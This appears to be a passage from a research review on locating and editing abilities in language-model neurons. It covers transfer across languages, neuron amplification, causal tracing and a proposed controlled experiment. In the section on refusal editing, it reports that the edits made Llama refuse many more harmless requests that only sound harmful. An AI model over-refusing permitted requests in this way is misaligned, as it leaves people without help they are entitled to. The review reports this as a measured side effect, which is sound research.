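W = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + A_K B_K + frozen remainder

The method treats each product AB as one basic ability. During training, it repeatedly regroups the simple matrices so that gradients are similar within each group and nearly at right angles between groups. In theory, learning one ability then interferes little with the others.

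BADIT scored 2.68 ROUGE points higher than GainLoRA, an existing method for multi-task training, when six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families learned 15 language tasks one after another. When the models learned all the tasks together, its average advantage was 2.1 points. BADIT also scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than training on each task separately, so learning several tasks helped slightly. Nearly all the other methods did worse than separate training.

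These gains are useful but weak evidence about abilities. A group of weights counts as an ability because of its size and gradients, and nobody checked whether any group corresponds to something like arithmetic. Better separation of gradients could explain the gains even if no group does. In three of the models, leaving out the regrouping lowered joint-training scores by 1.0 to 1.3 points, and leaving out the initial decomposition lowered them by 0.6 to 0.9. The comparison doesn't include Leng and Xiong's method. The models had also trained on all 15 tasks, so we can't tell whether the supposed abilities would help with a sixteenth.

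### Moving an ability to another language or model

Researchers also use "transfer" for copying an ability from one place to another. In *Extracting and Combining Abilities For Building Multi-lingual Ability-enhanced Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve a model's maths and science abilities in Spanish, Bengali and Telugu using specialised texts in English only.

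They first trained Llama 3 8B briefly on English maths texts and selected the neurons whose weights changed most. They located neurons for English in the same way with general texts. They then trained two copies of the original model, one on maths and general texts together and one on general texts alone, changing only the located neurons. The difference gives the ability weights:

ability weights = α × (change from maths and general text) − β × (change from general text)

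The subtraction is supposed to remove what the model learned about English and keep what it learned about maths. It is similar to subtracting sentiment scores from maths scores, but it happens after training. The final step adds the ability weights to the model, along with weights for the other languages, but only in the weight matrices where the two kinds of change were least alike.

| Method | Training text, in billions of tokens | Maths in three languages | Science in three languages |
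|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 32.5% | 40.3% |
| Train on English maths or science | 4 | 26.8% | 38.2% |
| Train on that and general text in all languages | 20 | 34.3% | 41.0% |
| Add all weight changes without separating them | 12 | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| Add ability and language weights | 12 | 35.7% | 41.4% |

Separating the ability from the language clearly beat adding all the changes, though adding compact versions of the same changes reached 34.0% and 40.9%. The improvement over the original model is modest, at 24 more correct answers out of 750 in maths and about one more in a hundred in science.

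Chen, Zhou and colleagues located the neurons using a broad collection of web pages about maths rather than problems from the test they used. This is closer to ability-level localisation than selecting neurons on GSM8K. But they didn't extract weights from a single benchmark for comparison, so we can't conclude from the result that the broader texts were better.

The maths edit had little effect on other subjects tested in English. Scores rose by 0.22 points on MMLU and 0.80 on the programming benchmark MBPP, and stayed the same on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Ordinary training on the same maths texts lowered the three scores by 2.4 to 7.0 points.

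In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) moved abilities between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths specialist, is worse at science in most languages than the general model Qwen2.5-7B. To restore the lost ability, they gave both models the same science problems in nine languages and looked for the channels whose activations differed most between the two models. A channel is one number in the output of any part of the network, so channels include much more than feed-forward neurons. They selected the top 1% for each language, which together contained 4.73% of the weights, and moved those weights in the maths model 40% of the way towards the general model's values.

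The transfer raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, from 12.3% to 16.0%, compared with 25.5% for the general model. Brief training on maths and science then raised it to 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for the same training without the transfer. Maths accuracy in English and Chinese barely changed after the transfer alone, falling from 88.2% to 87.4%.

Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The general model was therefore hardly better than guessing, and the maths model must often have failed to give a valid answer. The edit may have restored the habit of choosing an option in Bengali or Thai, with little effect on scientific reasoning.

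The located channels also depend more on language than on subject. The table shows the overlap as a share of the selected channels. The overlap would be about 1% by chance.

| Channels compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| English maths and English science | 67.6% |
| Arabic maths and Arabic science | 80.9% |
| English maths and Arabic maths | 25.3% |
| English science and Arabic science | 26.5% |

Jin and colleagues describe the channels as specific to an ability, meaning a subject in a particular language. But if the channels were mainly for maths, the two maths sets should overlap more than the two Arabic sets. The method seems to find what a model needs to work in a language, which would fit the suspicion about valid answers.

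Localisation isn't always necessary for this kind of transfer. The researchers also merged three Llama 2 models specialised in maths, science and code. Merging only the located channels gave an average score of 41.8%, while adding all the weight changes gave 41.6%.

Neither kind of transfer is much evidence of whether an edit generalises. When researchers copy weights from a model that is good at science, a higher science score shows that the copying worked. To generalise, the edit would have to help with a task that played no part in choosing or producing it. The researchers located the channels with other science questions, so GPQA is unseen in that sense, but the copied weights came from a model that could already answer it about as well as the researchers could hope the edited model would.

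### Amplifying neurons that are active in good reasoning

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, strengthened neurons without any training. They had a model write several solutions to each problem in the MATH training set and sorted the solutions into good and bad, checking by hand for right answers reached through faulty steps. For each feed-forward neuron they calculated

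r = average activation in good solutions / average activation in bad solutions

and kept neurons from the top 10% whose ratio also exceeded a fixed threshold. The typical selected neuron was about 1.16 times as active in good solutions. They then multiplied the activations of these neurons by 1.1 while the model solved new problems, a much gentler edit than doubling.

| Model | No edit | Random neurons amplified | Located neurons amplified |
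|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7% | 28.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.7% | 47.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2% | 47.4% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.6% | 14.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen Math | 75.1% | 75.0% | 76.9% |

The gains on MATH are small but similar across five models, and amplifying random neurons gave none. Tang and colleagues also amplified the neurons with the largest activations, which slightly lowered the average score in every model. So the improvement seems to depend on choosing neurons by comparing good solutions with bad ones.

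They then tested the edit on two benchmarks unrelated to maths. CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Edit | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.30% | 66.08% |
| Random neurons amplified | 68.55% | 65.79% |
| Neurons from an earlier method for isolating maths | 69.21% | 67.69% |
| Located neurons amplified | 70.27% | 69.57% |

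The edit carried over well, gaining 2.0 points on one and 3.5 on the other, about as much as on maths. Neurons specific to maths should help less outside it, so these neurons probably contribute to something broader, such as writing out a solution step by step or choosing a final answer. Most of them are in the last layers, which supports the second possibility.

Zeroing the same neurons in Llama 3.2 3B made it fail almost completely on maths, while zeroing random ones did little. Tang and colleagues conclude that the neurons are crucial to mathematical reasoning. However, Ji and colleagues found that removing a small set of keystone neurons can stop a model from doing anything, and no figures show whether zeroing Tang and colleagues' neurons also harms other tasks. The improvements are therefore better evidence of what those neurons do than the damage is.

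Dong and colleagues, who also compared right and wrong solutions, report larger gains on hard competitions, but their tests were much smaller. Both the neurons they edit and the classifier that determines when to edit them could depend on the target task. They trained the classifier on data from the benchmark itself for GSM8K and MBPP, and on data from the parent dataset for MATH-500. So on these three benchmarks, even edits to neurons found on AIME used some information from the target task.

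AMC-12 is the clearest test of whether the edit carries over, because both the neurons and the classifier came from AIME. Accuracy rose from 65.93% to 71.43% in Qwen3-1.7B, or five more right answers out of 91, and by three answers in a larger model. But AIME and AMC-12 are similar tasks, since both are American school maths competitions, and five answers could easily be luck. Dong and colleagues' control with random neurons lowered accuracy, but they ran it only on AIME.

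### Recalling an answer or working it out

*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether an edit works on another task. The researchers looked for neurons that make a model work out an answer instead of recalling one, using two tasks where the model could do either. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in the hidden state, not an intermediate feed-forward unit.

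In the first task, in-context inference, a model reads that Rose is an eagle, Rose is crimson and Vicky is an eagle. The right inference is that Vicky is crimson, but the training data gave red as the answer for Vicky. The second task is to add four numbers. Whenever the last two formed one of ten special pairs, the training data gave a meaningless code instead of the sum, so the model could later either produce the code or add the numbers.

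The researchers collected pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as the same sum with its first two numbers swapped, where the model recalled the answer to one prompt and worked out the answer to the other. They ranked neurons by how well their values predicted which of the two the model would do, then shifted the values of the top neurons in proportion to the average difference between the two kinds of response. The table shows how often this produced the intended change in Llama 3.2 3B. The middle column gives results for a model they had trained again on the same task from a different random start.

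| Task and intended change | Neurons from the same task | Same neurons, retrained model | Neurons from the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: recall to working out | 65.9% | 62.5% | 65.9% |
| Inference: working out to recall | 50.9% | 54.8% | 22.8% |
| Addition: recall to working out | 92.3% | 77.1% | 15.4% |
| Addition: working out to recall | 66.7% | 57.4% | 9.3% |

The neurons carried over fairly well after retraining, so they aren't an accident of a single training run. They carried over much less reliably to another task. Addition neurons were as effective as inference neurons at making the model draw an inference, but inference neurons hardly affected addition. Huang, Fu and colleagues suggest that addition is more tightly structured and therefore yields more specific neurons.

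The low figures may also come from very few cases. A rate of 15.4% would be 2 out of 13, and 9.3% would be 5 out of 54. The shares of the other outcomes also fit these totals.

They point out that even the weak transfer beats random neurons, which succeeded 0% of the time, but this control is unfair. They shifted each random neuron by a random amount up to the largest shift in the real edit, so the random shifts were probably much larger on average than the real ones. The model then always gave an answer that was neither the recalled one nor the right one, which suggests that the random shifts disrupted the model. Since swapping two numbers was enough to change the model's response, smaller random shifts might also have changed it 10% or 15% of the time.

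These results show that judging carry-over from one pair of tasks in one direction can be misleading. If the researchers had tried only the addition neurons, and only to make the model work out its answers, they would have found perfect transfer. Combining the pairs from both tasks before ranking the neurons might have removed neurons that serve only one task, but testing this would have required a third task.

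### Which tasks were really unseen

A task is unseen if nobody used its data to locate or train the neurons. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* reports no test on an unseen task. Leng and Xiong's main experiment does include unseen tasks, since six of the datasets played no part in training, but their experiment with a fixed number of neurons does not, because it selects neurons using the test tasks. Huang, Fu and colleagues' test meets only part of the definition, because the neurons were located using a different task but the model had been trained on the test task.

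Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested on unseen maths and science benchmarks, and Jin and colleagues tested on GPQA, also an unseen dataset. Both teams, though, mainly aimed to move an ability to another language or model. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, AMC-12 is unseen. Meta_Math is also formally unseen after training on GSM8K, but the two datasets are nearly the same.

CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA are the best examples of an edit carrying over to unseen tasks, because Tang and colleagues found the neurons on maths problems, the new tasks are clearly different, and amplifying random neurons didn't produce the same gains. Since they used a single dataset to locate the neurons, the experiment doesn't show whether neurons located on several kinds of reasoning would have done better.

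## Whether the location is what makes the edit work

An edit can work, and even carry over to unseen tasks, for reasons unrelated to its location. Training any small part of a model on maths problems may teach the model to answer in the required form. Huang and colleagues therefore trained random neurons as a control. But several experiments suggest that beating random neurons isn't always enough to show that a method has found the right location.

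### Facts that can be edited almost anywhere

The doubt goes back to a study of facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and measured how much each layer seemed to matter for recalling the fact, and how well an edit to that layer replaced the fact with a false one. If editing works best where the model keeps the fact, edits should work better in layers that matter more for recall.

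To find out where a layer matters, they used causal tracing. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in and around one layer and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

Score = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

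In this example, the noise cut the probability from 0.923 to 0.001. A layer that brought it back to 0.462 would score one half. The edits mainly used ROME, which changes the second matrix of a single feed-forward layer.

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between the tracing score and the edit's success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

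Part of this is a ceiling effect. ROME's edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing score to explain. But the tracing score never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, even with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model surer of it. The high scores across layers also mean that an edit's success at one layer is no evidence that the fact is stored there.

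Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override a fact carried in another, since all layers add to the same hidden state. They still accept that causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but they treat the best place to change it as a separate question.

This may not extend to abilities. Hase and colleagues compared whole layers, each with thousands of neurons, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently. To replace a fact, an edit only has to make the model give one fixed answer whenever a certain subject comes up. The right answer to an addition problem changes with the numbers, so an edit that makes a model better at addition has to improve the calculation or something it depends on, and there are probably fewer places to do that.

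On the other hand, some apparent gains in ability may come from learning something as simple as a fact. Training almost any part of a model could perhaps teach it a single habit, such as answering with a letter. The objection is therefore most serious for gains that the answer format could explain, such as those from training on Emotion and testing on maths.

### Neurons for a fact or for a question

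Even the idea that a fact has a location may be too simple. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, located neurons separately for several phrasings of each fact and measured the share that appeared for more than one phrasing. In Llama 3 8B, this share fell below a fixed consistency threshold for 77% of facts under all three localisation methods used. With a threshold derived from the data, the figure was 70%.

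This inconsistency limits how well an edit carries over to other phrasings of the same fact. Erasing the neurons for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact scored only 0.04 out of 1 on this measure, compared with 0.30 for more consistent facts. The researchers conclude that the neurons for an inconsistent fact are tied to the wording of the question rather than to the fact.

Erasing every neuron located for any of the phrasings raised the carry-over to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. A better compromise was to score each neuron on all the phrasings together:

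Score = β₁ × (average over phrasings) − β₂ × (standard deviation over phrasings)

The neurons chosen this way gave a carry-over of 0.30 and raised perplexity by only 9%.

This is like pooling datasets, but it penalizes neurons that matter only occasionally. In the earlier example, a plain average ranked a neuron that helped a lot on 2% of problems above one that helped a little on all of them. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the first neuron's score drops from 0.012 to −0.072, while the second's stays at 0.010.

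The improvement from 0.04 to 0.30 is encouraging for pooling, but Chen, Cao and colleagues used the same phrasings to choose the neurons and to test the edit. Testing the edit on a phrasing left out of the selection would have been fairer. The sets may also differ in size, and an edit to a larger set may carry over better simply because the set is larger.

### Edits that adapt to their location

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a behaviour, truthfulness, instead of a fact. An earlier method had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed direction to each head's output. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The picked heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which would normally count as good evidence that the behaviour is located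 in them.

They then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Random heads often did as well as the located ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 random single heads, five were enough on their own. The original edit had probably favoured the located heads because it relied on the same activations used to locate them.

The same problem could affect Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which amplifying random neurons didn't help. They had chosen neurons that were more active in good solutions, but reducing a random neuron's activation might have worked better than amplifying it. Their control shows that amplification helps only when applied to the chosen neurons, but it doesn't rule out that a different edit to other neurons could bring the same improvement.

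In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose where the facts would be stored, so the location was not in doubt. They taught Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B facts about fictitious authors by training only a random 10% of the rows of W₂, the weights that determine what each neuron adds to the hidden state. They then trained the models to forget the facts by changing either those rows or an equally large random set of other rows.

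The experiment covered four forgetting methods on both models, with five random seeds and two measures of the balance between forgetting these facts and keeping other knowledge. The true location had no significant advantage in any of the 16 comparisons (p was always above 0.3). Five seeds may be too few to detect a small advantage, but the averages were also nearly equal.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known weights, but reached a more favourable conclusion. They restricted a simple forgetting method to those weights and compared it with existing methods that weren't given the location. The restricted method erased email addresses at least as well as the best of them, and fewer addresses came back after further training. The location may therefore affect how long an edit lasts, which Lee and colleagues' two measures don't capture. However, the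 comparison doesn't include the same method restricted to random weights, so the location may not be the reason for the difference. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method was just as resistant to further training.

The closest test for abilities is in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, which studies modules, meaning whole weight matrices. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of 53 skills, such as planning or working memory, are needed to answer the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned three models from the Llama 2 family on each dataset to see which modules kept most of their weights. They combined the two results to link modules to skills, and grouped modules with similar skills into communities.

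Researchers trained one community of modules at a time on datasets that needed its skills. This changed the weights more than training an equally large random set of modules, but accuracy was about the same. Training every module gave the highest accuracy. The researchers advise against selecting modules rigidly by skill and recommend fine-tuning that draws on the whole network.

This is some evidence against ability-level localisation, since the communities come from many datasets. But modules are very large. A single feed-forward matrix in Llama 2-7B contains weights for 11,008 neurons, most of which may have nothing to do with the skill. The random modules were also of the same type as the ones they replaced and only one or two layers away, so they may have similar functions. And the skills that relied on the same modules matched categories such as memory or language no better than chance,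 so defining abilities differently might have changed the result.

### Neurons with substitutes

Zeroing neurons involves no fitting, so the result should depend more on which neurons are chosen. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of choosing neurons in five models. They count each row of the attention and feed-forward matrices as a neuron. A good method should give its lowest ranks to the rows that a model can do without, so they zeroed the 30% that each method ranked lowest and measured perplexity on ordinary text.

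In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 98 with integrated gradients and about 140,000 with activation size. Combining integrated gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the output backwards one layer at a time, gave the lowest perplexity, 66. Activation size gave almost the same ranking from 8 examples as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994, so a method can be very consistent and still produce a bad ranking.

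Eswar and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. They zeroed rows that push the model to comply with harmful requests more than with similar harmless ones. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer.

| Kind of request | Refused with located rows zeroed | Refused with random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
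| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The particular rows matter here, not just the layers they are in, but more than one set of rows works. The sets chosen with LRP and integrated gradients had a Jaccard index of only 3% to 6%, compared with 0.5% for LRP and random rows, yet editing either set made the model refuse.

The edits for hate and crime carried over to a separate benchmark of harmful requests, where the model refused 76% to 98% of them. The edits also raised refusals of harmless requests that merely sound harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 22 to 34 points.

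In Qwen3-8B, the rows selected for hate and crime requests overlapped by 44.5% (Jaccard index), while neither set overlapped by more than 13% with those for medical or legal requests. Eswar and colleagues predict that a single set selected on hate and crime together would work for both, but leave testing this to future work. That experiment would be a small test of pooling, and a better one if it included a third, similar kind of request that was not used to select the rows.

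Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that neurons can have substitutes too. They re-examined a claim that a tiny set of neurons both predicts and controls hallucination, meaning a model stating something false as if it were true. For Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from neuron activity, using a penalty that excludes most neurons. The classifier kept ten or fewer of the 348,160 neurons and predicted well on two of three question sets.

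Zeroing these neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop wasn't specific to the located neurons. If those neurons simply caused hallucinations, zeroing them should have raised accuracy. But the classifier may also have kept neurons that predict right answers, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may just have damaged the model generally.

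Of the 22 neurons located on the three question sets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier's penalty keeps one somewhat arbitrarily, and a slightly different sample of questions can change which one. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets of neurons that overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 45% to 69%.

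No neuron appeared in the sets for all three sources of questions, but the classifier trained on trivia also worked on biomedical questions, scoring 0.868, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Datasets can therefore share an ability even when their neuron sets overlap little, because a method may pick different but interchangeable neurons each time. However, the classifier only reads the neurons, and an edit to them might not carry over as well.

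### A comparison that would isolate the location

None of these studies compares the three sets that matter most here: random neurons, neurons identified using one dataset, and neurons identified using several pooled datasets. The experiment proposed earlier, which compares one maths dataset with four pooled ones, would also need a random set of neurons of the same size and some further controls.

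The sets have to be the same size because larger ones affect more tasks of every kind. Trying several sizes would also help. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers could recognise grammatical sentences even from random sets of neurons, but that the advantage of selected neurons grew as the sets shrank. Lee and colleagues' sets contained 10% of the rows, which may be enough for almost any location to work, so a comparison at 0.1% could turn out differently.

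Each random set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the located set it is compared with. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) found that procedural reasoning carried over best when researchers trained add-on weights in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, even when the number of trained weights was roughly equal. Without matched layers, a located set could outperform a random one only because it has more neurons in the middle layers. The pooled and single-dataset sets may be distributed differently across layers, so each needs its own random set.

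If the edit is training, researchers have to train every set of neurons on the same examples. Otherwise the pooled neurons might do better because they were trained on four datasets, rather than because of how they were chosen. Researchers should also use the learning rate that works best for each set, which answers Wang and Veitch's objection. They should choose that rate on held-out problems from the original datasets, because the unseen tasks have to stay out of tuning. Ablation needs neither training examples nor a learning rate, so it is worth running as well, although it can't show which neurons are best for improving a model.

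To detect general neurons and format neurons, the unseen tasks should include both near ones (maths in a new format) and far ones (other subjects in the original format). A simple measure of what pooling adds is

Advantage = (near, pooled − near, single) − (far, pooled − far, single)

where each term is the change in accuracy that the edit causes, or the loss in the case of ablation. Suppose training the pooled neurons adds 6 points on near tasks and 3 on far ones, while training the single-dataset neurons adds 4 and 2. The advantage is then (6 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 1 point.

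Ruling out luck requires repeated runs with new samples of problems for locating the neurons, new random sets and new training seeds. Each of the four datasets should also serve in turn as the single dataset, in case one is unusually good or bad. A second method of scoring importance would also help, because *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found in 17 models that which language seemed to have its own neurons depended on the scoring method.

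Detecting small differences also requires many test problems. If two edited models are tested on separate sets of 1,000 problems and each gets about half right, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. Testing both models on the same 1,000 problems is more precise, because only the problems that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the problems, the standard error is about √(0.1/1,000), or 1 point. A difference of 2 points, about the size of Tang and colleagues' gains on maths, would then be just detectable.

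The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| Near tasks | Far tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All sets have the same effect | All sets have the same effect | The location doesn't matter for this edit |
| Both located sets beat random ones equally | Little effect from any set | One dataset is enough to find the neurons |
| Pooled set has the largest effect | Little effect from any set | Ability-level localisation carries over better |
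| Pooled set has the largest effect | Pooled set has the largest effect, by as much | Pooling has found more general neurons |

If the pooled set works better, one more control could test whether the edit depends on those particular neurons. Researchers could replace each neuron with the one outside the set that correlates with it most strongly, similar to a test that Cavus and colleagues propose. If the substitutes work as well, pooling is still the better way to choose neurons, but the ability isn't confined to those neurons.

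The ablation part of this experiment should need only modest compute. Eswar and colleagues produced and tested 70 edited models in about six days of computing on a single GPU, trying dozens of settings for most of them.
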